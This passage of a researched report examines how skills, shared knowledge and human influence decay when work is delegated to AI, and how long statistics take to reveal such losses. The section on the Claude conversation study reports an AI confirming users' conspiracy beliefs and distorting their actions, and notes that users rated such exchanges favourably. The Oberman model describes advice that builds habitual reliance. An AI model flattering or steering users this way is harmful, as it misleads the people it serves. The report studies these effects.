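where L is the labour that the next aircraft needs, A is a constant, E is the firm's experience and β is a negative number that sets how fast the firm learns. In the traditional version, E is the number of aircraft built so far, so it can never fall. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed that in their 1990 study of wartime shipyards by letting experience shrink every month:

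experience this month = δ × experience last month + units built last month

If δ, the share of its experience a firm keeps from one month to the next, is 1, the firm forgets nothing. If δ is 0.96, a factory with 100 aircraft's worth of experience that builds nothing for a year restarts with 61 aircraft's worth, and its next aircraft takes more labour than its last. Researchers estimate δ by finding the value that best reproduces the actual labour record.

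The method can separate learning from forgetting only when production is uneven. On a steady line, Benkard notes, a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting can look the same as a 20% learning rate with no forgetting.

### From ten weeks to never

Argote, Beckman and Epple studied American yards that mass-produced Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They concluded that the yards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, according to kingcnut, who takes the figures from a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used better data from the National Archives and found much less forgetting. Hidalgo gives the revised rate as 3% to 6% a month, though Thompson writes that it "may well be zero". Benkard estimated a loss of 4% a month for the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner built between 1970 and 1984. *Learning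 and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found virtually no loss in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm.

The half-lives in the table are conversions of these monthly rates and assume that the rate stays constant.

| Setting | Experience lost per month | Half-life | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime shipyards, 1990 estimate | 15% to 25% | 2.4 to 4.3 months | 3% to 14% |
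| Wartime shipyards, 2007 estimate | 3% to 6%, possibly zero | 11 to 23 months, possibly no loss | 48% to 69%, possibly all |
| L-1011 airliner | 4% | 17 months | 61% |
| Architectural engineering firm | Almost none | Too long to estimate | Almost all |

A firm that loses half of its experience loses less than half of its ability. Benkard estimates that doubling Lockheed's experience would have cut labour per aircraft by 35% to 40%. Halving it would therefore have raised labour per aircraft by 54% to 67%, and a full year without production would have raised it by about 36% to 43%. Lockheed could still have built airliners, but at greater expense.

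### What happened to the L-1011

Lockheed's early record looks like a typical learning curve. By the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, labour per aircraft had fallen to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first one took. It then rose again, reaching a second peak with the 181st aircraft in March 1980, just as output was also peaking. Demand for airliners had fluctuated sharply in the 1970s, and Lockheed's output had varied between four and 42 aircraft a year.

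That timing helps rule out some other explanations. If Lockheed had simply kept idle workers on the payroll, labour per aircraft would have been highest when output was lowest, which it was not. A three-month strike in late 1977 is also an unlikely cause, because it came during a slump and affected few aircraft. When Benkard added forgetting to the traditional model, the unexplained variation fell by more than three-quarters.

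Some of the rise came from Lockheed's introduction of a shorter version of the aircraft in 1978. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the production tasks were the same in both versions. Unless the model accounts for this, its estimate of forgetting includes the work of learning a new product. The same problem may have inflated the 1990 shipyard figures, since Thompson's data made it possible to control for changes in what the yards were building.

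Lockheed's labour contract probably made matters worse. Senior workers could move into better jobs when they opened up, and displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs, and each then had to learn a new one. Production was also so slow that workers repeated some tasks only rarely.

Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot very much. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) reports that Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski found that shortages of parts and labour explain much of the extra cost. They had no direct data on missing parts for the L-1011, so they used a substitute measure. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, a rival of Lockheed.

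They also looked at strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon returned to normal. They attribute this to supervisors who kept working on the line and so stayed in practice. But strikes are a weak test, because at Benkard's rate a three-month stoppage would raise labour per aircraft by only 8% or 9%.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, argues that there is too little direct evidence that organisational learning is why unit costs reliably fall as firms produce more. Larger production runs are also cheaper because of economies of scale. If scale explains the fall, then a rise in costs when production slows is not evidence of lost memory. Scale does not easily explain the L-1011 case, however, because labour per aircraft rose in the late 1970s while output was also rising.

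The fast shipyard rates of 1990 are best left out of any forecast. A half-life of one to two years is plausible for a factory with high turnover, though it could be much longer. The architectural firm is a closer match for the office work that people now delegate to AI, and its result is reassuring. But it is only one firm, and if its workload was steady, any forgetting would have been hard to detect with the method used.

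### Turnover or disuse

Organisations can lose experience because workers leave or because those who stay get out of practice. The difference matters for AI because it can stop people practising long before anyone leaves. Factory records cannot separate the two causes, but *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) does so using data on individual paramedics who attended trauma emergencies in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. Turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the decay of individual skills.

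If the same split applied at Lockheed, disuse alone would account for a loss of about 1.3% a month, a half-life of a little over four years. This is a rough illustration, because ambulance services have unusually high turnover and their work is very different from building aircraft. It does suggest that when AI takes over the work, an organisation forgets more slowly while its staff stay than once they start to leave.

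The equation for experience also covers partial delegation. If a firm has steady output and loses 4% of its experience a month, its experience eventually levels off at 25 months' worth of production, where gains equal losses. If the firm then delegates half of its work to AI, its experience falls towards half of its old level, the same pattern as in Caosun and Aral's law for one worker. The firm loses a fifth of its experience after about 12 months, or after five and a half months if it delegates everything. These delays come from a model, and the 4% rate is disputed.

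### Work that stopped and had to start again

An organisation that slows production can see forgetting in its cost records, but one that stops may discover the loss only when it needs the work again. Britain designed its Vanguard-class missile submarines in the 1980s and did not take on another full submarine design until the Astute class, which it ordered in 1997. It expected the first boat, HMS Astute, in 2005, but the boat did not join the navy until 2010. By 2003 the programme was so far behind that the Ministry of Defence agreed to pay about £430 million more. The builder, BAE Systems, brought in experienced designers from the American company Electric Boat, who were available because the United States had never stopped building submarines. The long gap was one cause of these problems, but the ministry had also given up much of its own supervision of design, and the builder was adopting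 new design software.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that something similar could happen with nuclear weapons. They suggested that if designers stopped work without training successors, anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them.

The United States later had this problem with Fogbank, a classified material that its weapons plants had made in the 1980s. The country needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads, but by then nearly everyone who had made it had retired or left, and the plants had kept few records of the process. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the trouble had cost an extra $69 million and delayed the programme by at least a year. Even after engineers rebuilt the process, the product was faulty. The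 Los Alamos weapons laboratory found that the original process had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors.

In both cases, the organisations did not notice for years that they had lost knowledge, because they had no reason to use it. Delegating work to AI can hide such a loss for even longer, because the work still gets done.

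### The fall of Stack Overflow

Programmers used to keep much of their shared knowledge on Stack Overflow, a website where people post coding problems and others answer them in public. Catrinescu gives its monthly number of new questions:

| Date | New questions in the month |
|---|---|
| 2014 (peak) | Over 200,000 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | Tens of thousands |
| December 2025 | 3,862 |
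| July 2026 | About 1,400 |

The decline began well before chatbots, as search engines and software documentation improved, and then accelerated. The December 2025 figure was 78% lower than a year earlier, and the number has halved about every five months since late 2024.

Chatbots are very probably the main cause of the later fall. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites research on Stack Overflow that supports this. It also cites a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less in the areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. A general loss of interest in Wikipedia would have affected all areas, not just these.

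Less knowledge has been lost than a 99% fall in questions suggests, because the old answers are still online and many of the missing questions had presumably been answered before. What is being lost is solutions to new problems, such as a bug in a library released last month. A programmer who fixes one with a chatbot's help has no reason to write up the solution, so the next programmer and the next AI model may have nothing to learn from. Nobody knows how many such solutions have gone unrecorded.

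This was easy to detect because anyone can count the questions. But no one is responsible for the programming community's shared knowledge as a manager is for a department, so it is unclear who would respond.

### How good advice could drain shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues modelled this process. In their model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge, each worth little without the other. General knowledge is the same for everyone, such as how bonds and shares work. Context-specific knowledge is about one person's situation, such as how much risk they can take. People acquire both through the same effort, and part of what they learn adds to a common stock. They have little reason to care about that part, because most of the benefit goes to others. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who tracks down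 a rare bug. The engineer benefits from fixing it, but explaining the fix publicly mainly helps strangers.

AI then gives people good advice about their own situations. They rationally put less effort into learning, and each of them is better off at first. But they also add less to the shared stock of general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes unless people keep renewing it. As that stock shrinks, further learning becomes less worthwhile, since context-specific facts are hard to use without general understanding. If people cut their effort sharply enough in response, general knowledge can fall to zero, even though the AI's personal advice remains excellent.

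In a made-up example of such a trap, the stock of general knowledge starts at 100 and a tenth of it goes out of date every year. Once the stock falls below 50, people understand too little to learn much from their own work, so they contribute far less to it.

| Added to the stock each year | Stock above 50 | Stock below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 2 |
| With very good AI | 4 | 1 |

Without AI, people add as much as goes out of date, and the stock of knowledge stays at 100. When very good AI arrives, contributions drop by 60% at once, but the stock takes 17 years to fall to 50. If people gave up the AI in year 16, the stock would climb back towards 100, but if they waited until year 18, it would be at 49 and would keep falling towards 20 even without the AI. Someone who watched only the stock would see a slow decline, whereas a count of contributions, such as the number of questions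 on Stack Overflow, would show the change in the first year.

In the actual model, the threshold rises as AI becomes more accurate, until no starting stock is safe. AI can leave people better off if it is moderately accurate, but worse off in the long run if it is very accurate. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums and professional networks, always help. So does compulsory training, which keeps people learning even when AI removes their private reason to do so. The policy Acemoglu and colleagues study begins by temporarily suspending AI advice so that the stock can recover.

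The model measures time in generations of decision-makers, not years, so it cannot give a half-life or a date for the loss. It also assumes at first that AI produces no general knowledge, which is already untrue in some fields. The paper itself mentions AI's role in designing proteins. In an extension where AI does add general knowledge, the total stock settles at a low level instead of vanishing. These additions count towards unassisted capacity only if people can understand and use them without AI.

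### Who keeps knowledge alive

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out old people. Everyone in it belongs to a single generation, chooses once how hard to learn and responds to the same incentive. Real communities contain several generations, including experienced people who teach, edit and correct because they care about their successors or their reputation. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers of evolutionary anthropology, who feed and teach children after their own childbearing years. In hunter-gatherer societies, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age. Robbins argues that AI advice does not remove experienced people's reason to contribute, so general knowledge never falls to zero.

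Robbins is right about total loss, and the extension in which AI adds knowledge works the same way. But a community can lose most of its knowledge without losing all of it. In the invented example, people add one unit a year even in the worst case, and the stock still falls from 100 towards 10. The outcome depends on how much the older generation contributes. If it added two more units a year from the start, the stock would level off at 60, safely above the threshold.

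If newcomers no longer get enough practice to join the older generation Robbins is counting on, that generation will slowly shrink, so it may delay a collapse by a few decades without preventing it. Some of its members also need newcomers to ask questions. An expert who enjoys answering on Stack Overflow has little to do when only 1,400 questions arrive in a month.

### Can AI remember for us?

AI might also solve part of the problem it creates. It can transcribe meetings, index old files and answer newcomers' questions about old decisions. Good records should slow both kinds of forgetting that David and Brachet describe, because existing staff can use them to refresh their memories and new staff can use them to learn what former staff knew. Even before AI, few organisations kept such records well.

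AI can also pick up some knowledge that nobody writes down. Catrinescu describes how firms could train it on the drafts that senior staff correct and the work they approve, though how fast it would learn is unknown. Only a firm's own experts can supply knowledge specific to that firm, such as how its old computer systems work or how its regulator usually behaves, and they have to keep supplying it because it goes out of date.

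The Fogbank impurity shows the limit of asking experts what they know. But an AI that logged every measurement in the plant might have caught the impurity, because it would not have had to judge what was important. For processes that produce plenty of data, automatic recording could preserve more than the people involved could explain.

An organisation that can reach its records only through an AI loses that knowledge if the system fails or the supplier withdraws it, so the records do not count as unassisted capacity. Plain documents that staff can read without the AI are safer, but reading about a skill does not replace practising it. AI-kept records are therefore likely to do more to shorten the time needed to rebuild lost capacity than to prevent the loss, and they help only if someone can understand them.

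## How long statistics take to show a loss of influence or voice

Researchers would have to look for a loss of influence in statistics, because they can't switch off AI across a whole country to test whether its citizens still have a say, as a hospital can test its radiologists without AI. Most of the relevant statistics appear once a year or less often and respond to many things besides AI. Some could also stay level while influence falls.

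### What the loss would mean in numbers

Influence is harder to define than skill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places human agency on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), but notes that someone has to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A national score also doesn't show how influence is divided among people. A low score describes only the present, and the loss becomes permanent if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

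In the economy, a loss of influence would mean that people make a smaller share of the decisions about hiring, investment and spending. In politics, it would mean that policy responds less when citizens change their minds. Suppose a ten-point rise in public support for a bill used to raise its chance of passing by five points, and now raises it by one. By this measure, citizens have lost four-fifths of their influence, even if turnout hasn't changed.

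*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI's advice as its measure for individuals. In one example, a driver checks an assistant's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. The model is theoretical and leaves out a common case, in which the driver hears the suggested turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead and chooses a different route. Anyone measuring this share in practice would have to distinguish people who obey advice from people who use it to make their own decisions.

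### What Kulveit and colleagues would measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track the shares of national income going to labour and to AI, with AI counted separately from both labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would track how many people have personal relationships with AI and how deep these are. For politics, they would track AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, how well the usual democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

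Of these, only labour's share is a long-established official statistic. Researchers could measure the complexity of laws from public records, and AI companies' conversation data give a partial view of relationships with AI. Measuring most of the others would require firms and governments to record whether a person or an AI made each decision, which they have little reason to do now.

A first measurement of AI's share of corporate decisions would be informative even without the earlier data that new indicators usually lack, because the share was close to zero a few years ago. It would be harder to say what level is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list two related questions as open research problems, namely the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened and how to tell useful assistance from displacement.

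### The series that already exist

The table lists some established series that bear on influence or on the skills people need to exercise it. The dates are as of December 2026.

| Series | What it measures | How often | Time to publication | Next main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income (US official figures) | Share of output that goes to workers | Every quarter | One to two months | Early 2027 |
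| American National Election Studies | Whether people feel they have a say, and whether they trust the government | Every four years, around presidential elections | Several months | 2029 |
| V-Dem | Experts' ratings of elections, civil liberties and other parts of democracy | Every year | About three months | March 2027 |
| PISA | Reading, mathematics and science at age 15 | Every three years until 2025, now every four | About a year | 2030, if the lag stays the same |
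| PIAAC | Adults' literacy, numeracy and problem solving | About every ten years | More than a year | Early to mid-2030s |

The OECD runs both skills tests. The education news site K-12 Dive reports that PISA moved to a four-year cycle after 2025, so the wait between tests has grown just as students have taken up AI. Two smaller sets of PISA 2025 results will appear sooner, according to the OECD (2026), with foreign languages in April 2027 and a test of learning with digital tools in May.

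PIAAC's timing is worse. Its interviewers tested adults in 2022 and 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. The results are a good baseline from before AI spread, but there will be no comparable results until the next decade.

PISA and PIAAC are the only series in the table that test what people can do, and neither measures influence. They are still relevant because people who cannot weigh conflicting sources will struggle to judge what their government does. Labour's share of output is closer to a measure of influence, since it reflects how much the economy needs human work. Kulveit and colleagues say it has stayed at about 60% in America for over a century. The official series for American businesses uses a narrower definition and drifted downwards after 2000, long before language models could have affected it.

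### How many years a trend needs

Even a frequent and prompt series takes years to reveal a slow change, because it also rises and falls for other reasons. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how long this takes for records of ozone and ultraviolet radiation, and their method applies to other data too. With monthly readings, the number of years needed is

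n = [(3.3 × s/w) × √((1 + f)/(1 − f))]^(2/3)

where s is the noise, meaning the standard deviation of the readings around the trend, w is the size of the trend per year, and f is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. The 3.3 sets a 90% chance of detecting a real trend at the usual 95% confidence level. The correlation matters because noise that lingers for several months can look like a trend.

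An invented monthly index of influence has s = 1, w = 0.2 and f = 0.5. Then 3.3 × 1/0.2 is 16.5, the square root is 1.73, and their product is 28.6. Raising that to the power of two-thirds gives about nine years.

Few measures of influence are published monthly. If the index appeared once a year, with the same noise, trend and correlation between successive readings, the wait would be 2.3 times as long (the cube root of 12), or about 21 years. More frequent publication helps only when each new reading contains new information. Labour's share usually changes little from one quarter to the next, so four quarterly figures provide less than four times as much information as one yearly figure.

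A steeper trend takes less time to detect. If the yearly index fell by 1.0 a year instead of 0.2, the formula would give about seven years instead of 21. But the index would have fallen further by then, by seven compared with about four in the slow case.

Sudden jumps in the data make a trend take longer to detect. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that a 1% annual rise in ultraviolet radiation would take about 12 years to detect, or about 19 if the instrument were replaced halfway through and the replacement shifted the readings by an unknown amount. Social statistics have such jumps whenever a survey moves online or changes its questions, and the pandemic probably caused jumps in many series at once. Running the old and new methods side by side for a while removes much of the problem.

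The wait is also hard to predict, because estimating the correlation takes years of data. For one Japanese ozone station, the formula gave a wait of about 14 years. Estimating the correlation from only two years of readings would have given a plausible range of nine to 20 years.

The formula assumes that the data begin when the trend does. A long, steady record from before AI would shorten the wait, because it fixes the level from which the trend departs. In the best case, the wait falls by a little over a third, from 21 years to about 13. This might apply to labour's share if it really was flat before AI, but not to a new index, which has no earlier record.

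These years are counted from the start of the trend, so they overlap with the onset delay. Suppose a loss becomes serious when the yearly index has fallen three points. If the index falls 0.2 points a year, the onset delay is 15 years. If the trend becomes detectable in year 21, the detection delay is six years plus the time to publication. With a good earlier record, the trend would be detectable in year 13, two years before the loss became serious. These figures are illustrative, but they show that even slow statistics can sometimes reveal a decline before it becomes serious.

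### From a trend to a cause

PISA shows that even an undisputed decline can take a long time to explain. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD equates to about one and a half years of learning. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, puts the drop since 2018 at 25 points in his foreword to the results, and the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the drop since 2022 at about 14. Scores therefore fell by roughly one point a year from 2015 to 2018, three a year from 2018 to 2022 and five a year from 2022 to 2025. These rates are approximate because the averages may cover slightly different groups of countries.

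The record only partly fits AI as a cause of falling scores. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the last two rounds, but reading scores had peaked around 2012, a decade earlier. Average science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025, although students can use a chatbot for science homework just as easily. Even with data from thirteen years after the peak, Schleicher writes that "we cannot say for sure" what is behind the decline in reading, and suggests that teenagers read less for pleasure and skim more on screens.

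Students in PISA 2025 also answered questions about AI, and those who said they did not use it to draft their writing assignments scored higher than those who did. This could mean that drafting with AI harms learning, but weaker students may be more likely to want the help. Frequent users did better if they used AI to learn and someone had taught them to judge the quality of its answers. That comparison has the same problem, because better schools may be more likely to teach this skill.

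A stronger test would compare changes over time in groups that took up AI at different speeds. With PISA, researchers could first do this for 2025 to 2029, using results that would appear in about 2030. Results from a second round, to check that the difference persisted, would not appear until about 2034. Attributing a change to AI could therefore take another four to eight years after the 2025 results.

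Comparisons of this kind are quicker where data arrive continuously, as American payroll records do for jobs. But there is no similar monthly record of how much citizens affect policy.

### Why an indicator can stay level

Every series in the table could also look healthy while people lose influence. A hypothetical city planning office decides 1,000 applications a year. Before AI, officials changed 200 of their draft decisions after residents objected. Now an AI summarises the objections and recommends a decision, officials approve nearly all its recommendations without examining them, and objections change only 50 decisions. Turnout in the city's elections stays at 60% and residents can still object, even though their objections change a quarter as many decisions as before.

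Something like this could happen in national politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* goes further, with a scenario set around 2049 in which elections continue and representatives ratify recommendations from algorithms that nobody understands. The scenario is speculative and assumes far more delegation than governments practise today. Still, V-Dem's experts would have trouble recording such a change, because much of what they rate, such as free elections and an independent press, could remain in place.

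Surveys could even show trust in government rising while citizens lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that relied on AI might deliver better services with less crime and petty corruption. People might well trust such a government more. Survey questions about whether people feel they have a say are more relevant, but they measure perceived influence, and citizens who have never tried to change a decision may not know that it has become harder.

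Labour's share of income could also fail to show a loss of influence. If a firm keeps its managers on full pay to approve an AI's proposals, its wage bill stays the same even though its managers decide less.

The same problem arises for individuals. In Oberman's model, an AI can build up a person's reliance by giving advice that matches what they would have done anyway, so their actions would show no change at first. The change would appear later, when the advice differed from what they would have chosen and they followed it out of habit.

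A direct way to measure influence is to look at what happens when people and the AI disagree. The planning office could count how often its officials overrule the AI, but a low number would not necessarily mean they had lost influence, because the AI may have become very good or may already have taken their objections into account. A more informative test would be for an auditor to insert errors into some recommendations, count how many the officials catch, and stop the rest before they take effect. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, with the 80% power used earlier for colonoscopies, the auditor would need about 80 planted errors in each period. A large agency could manage that in a year. The test would show whether officials still check the AI's work, but not whether they listen to citizens when they do.

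### Faster evidence from conversations with AI

The quickest evidence so far about people's control over their own choices comes from an AI company's records. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and two of their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

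Sharma and colleagues define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their own values. For example, someone who cares about a forest might ask an AI to write a comment on a plan to clear it, then submit text that does not express their view. Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. For instance, a conversation has severe potential to distort a user's actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

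One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

| What the ratings show | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
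| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each |
| Signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

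Severe cases are rare, but many people use AI. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 of them daily. In the worst cases, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy. In others, users sent AI-written messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it.

These rates do not measure unassisted capacity. Sharma and colleagues do not count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a sailor who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. They rated dependence separately and reserved the highest level for people who cannot function without the AI, but a rating based on one conversation cannot show whether a person could function before using it.

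With such records, a company could in principle see a change in its users' conversations within days, whereas a yearly index of influence could need two decades to show a trend. Researchers would need about 570,000 conversations from each period to detect a rise of one-fifth in the rate of severe reality distortion with 80% power. The study's sample contained more than twice that number from a single week.

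Explaining a change is much harder. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the increase took several months, so the releases alone do not explain it. More users were discussing sensitive subjects, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Perhaps users had become more willing to confide in the AI, or the people who gave ratings had changed. As models improve, users may submit fewer ratings to complain about simple mistakes, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

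Users' ratings would have given no warning, since conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell well below average where users showed signs of having judged or acted against their own values, often because they expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs remained more satisfied than average, presumably because they still held those beliefs.

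The study treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a person from occasional questions to daily dependence, and it misses anyone who regrets taking the advice but never tells the AI. Claude's users may also differ from those of other assistants. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated ones for the longer comparison. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without such records, but Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so other AI companies could apply them to their own data. If the rates rose at several companies in the same months, a new model or a change in one company's users would be a less likely explanation.

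## Models of when reliance on AI becomes hard to reverse

Several models from 2026 suggest that people may not be able to take their work back from AI whenever they like, because those who have lost a skill have a reason to keep using the AI that replaced it. A late warning would then do more harm than if they could easily switch back. The evidence for this is still theoretical. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) call irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question". The models can still help show which speeds matter, and some of their numbers can be checked.

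### Staying after the advantage has gone

In a made-up translation agency, a day of unaided work is worth €300. A day of AI-assisted work is worth €270 after software costs, so the translators work unaided. Then the supplier cuts its price, AI-assisted work becomes worth €320 a day, and everyone switches. Two years later the old price returns, and AI-assisted work is worth €270 again. But by then the translators are out of practice and their unaided work is worth only €200 a day, so they keep using AI.

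The price is the same as at the start, but the agency now works differently. This is hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Going back would eventually earn the translators €30 a day more than staying with the AI, but they would first lose €70 a day while they relearned. Economists call this initial loss a switching cost. Here it comes from the translators' lost skill, and it grows the longer they use the AI.

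### Imitation, practice and lost skill

The Oxford mathematician Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies this effect in a large population. Each person works either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's skill s, which lies between 0 and 1. Work done with AI is worth the same amount, b, to everyone. Skill changes according to

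working alone: ds/dt = r(1 − s)

working with AI: ds/dt = −ks

where r is the speed of relearning and k the speed of erosion. These are the two extremes of Caosun and Aral's law of learning and forgetting, with no delegation and full delegation, except that the two speeds can differ.

From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague. If the colleague works the other way, the person copies them with probability

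0.5 + 0.4 × (colleague's payoff − own payoff)

Someone who earns 0.6 alone and sees an AI user earning 0.9 has a 62% probability of switching to AI. People compare their current earnings with their colleague's and do not work out what they would earn after switching. An AI user who copies a skilled colleague may no longer have the skill themselves.

If everyone is an expert, AI spreads only when b is above 1, meaning that AI-assisted work is worth more than expert work. The threshold for going back to independent work is lower. Someone who gives up AI when nobody has any skill left earns almost nothing at first, improves with practice and may return to AI at any time. Lambiotte shows that independent work spreads only if this holdout's skill, averaged over the time they hold out, is greater than b. Each holdout then converts more than one other person, on average, before returning to AI.

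The model's time unit is the average time between one look at a colleague and the next. If r is 0.2 per time unit, people return to independent work only when b is below 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, both experts and dependent people stay as they are. At b = 0.6, for instance, a dependent population keeps using AI even though AI-assisted work is worth 40% less than expert work.

Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI does not have to become as bad before people give it up. The speed of erosion does not affect this threshold, because a fully dependent population has already lost the skill, however long that took. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 holdouts among 10,000 simulated AI users and found that making erosion four times as fast did not change the threshold.

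Faster skill erosion makes it easier to slip into dependence. When b is 0.6 and erosion is slow, a population whose skills have adjusted to its habits tips towards full reliance once 71% of people use AI. The threshold falls to 48% when erosion is four times as fast.

Average skill can be a poor predictor of whether a population will end up using AI. Lambiotte simulated populations that all began with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it, depending on who had the skill. A unit of skill counted about three times as much if it belonged to someone working without AI, because colleagues could see that person doing well. A survey that reported only average skill and the share of AI users would not show how skill was divided between users and non-users.

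### How long an advantage has to last

Lambiotte tested how long a temporary advantage must last to keep people using AI after it ends. The population hardly used AI at the start, and b was set at 0.6. At each decision, people had a 2% chance of choosing at random, so there were always a few AI users to copy. Lambiotte then raised b to 1.2 for a while, as a period of low prices might, and returned it to 0.6.

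When the advantage lasted 15 time units, every simulated population went back to working alone. At 16 units, 30% stayed reliant on AI, and at 17 or more, all did. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 16 units is roughly four months. With a 0.5% chance of random choice, the critical duration rose to about 24 units, or five and a half months, because AI had fewer early users and took longer to spread.

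The table shows how the critical duration depends on erosion, with the half-lives calculated from Lambiotte's rates on the same weekly assumption.

| Erosion rate k (per week) | Half-life of skill while using AI | Critical duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 weeks | 37 weeks |
| 0.1 | 7 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 0.2 (baseline) | 3.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 0.4 | 12 days | 13 weeks |
| 0.8 | 6 days | 11 weeks |

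These half-lives are very short. Tatel and Ackerman's pooled experiments found a half-life of 6.5 months for accuracy among people who had only just learned a skill. Lambiotte summarises the simulations with the formula 9.1 + 1.4/k, which gives a critical duration of about 66 weeks, or 15 months, for a half-life of 6.5 months. That figure is rough because it lies outside the range that Lambiotte simulated. It would probably be longer for experienced workers.

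Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to any data, and the weekly interval is only an illustration. If people reconsidered monthly and every other rate slowed in proportion, four months would become 16. "Locked in" here means only that more than half of the population still used AI 400 time units later, or nearly eight years on the weekly assumption. Some of these populations would eventually escape lock-in by chance.

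The model also assumes that AI is worth as much to a novice as to an expert. In one version, Lambiotte let skilled people get more out of AI and let AI-assisted work lose value as it became common. The range of b in which both outcomes were stable then shrank from 0.24 to 0.05, because AI users who had lost their skill earned less. Lock-in is therefore a greater danger with AI that does the whole job than with AI that needs a capable user.

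Imitation may describe fairly well how freelancers choose their own software, but in a hospital the management decides, and it can plan ahead. Managers who expected the price of AI to rise could keep some staff in practice. If AI never loses its advantage, nobody in the model has a reason to return to working without it. The payoffs also leave out the value of having people who can catch the AI's errors.

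### A threshold in AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, ask how good AI has to be before human capability collapses. Their model follows two quantities, human capability H and the share of work delegated to AI, D, both between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the work they still do and forget at rate β through the work they delegate. The factor H + ε makes learning slow for people who have little skill. The constant ε, set at 0.01, represents what education can do for someone with no skill. In the second equation, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term represents peer pressure, with strength δ.

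Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different values of K. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, at 0.59 when K was 0.85, and at 0.16 when K was 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply.

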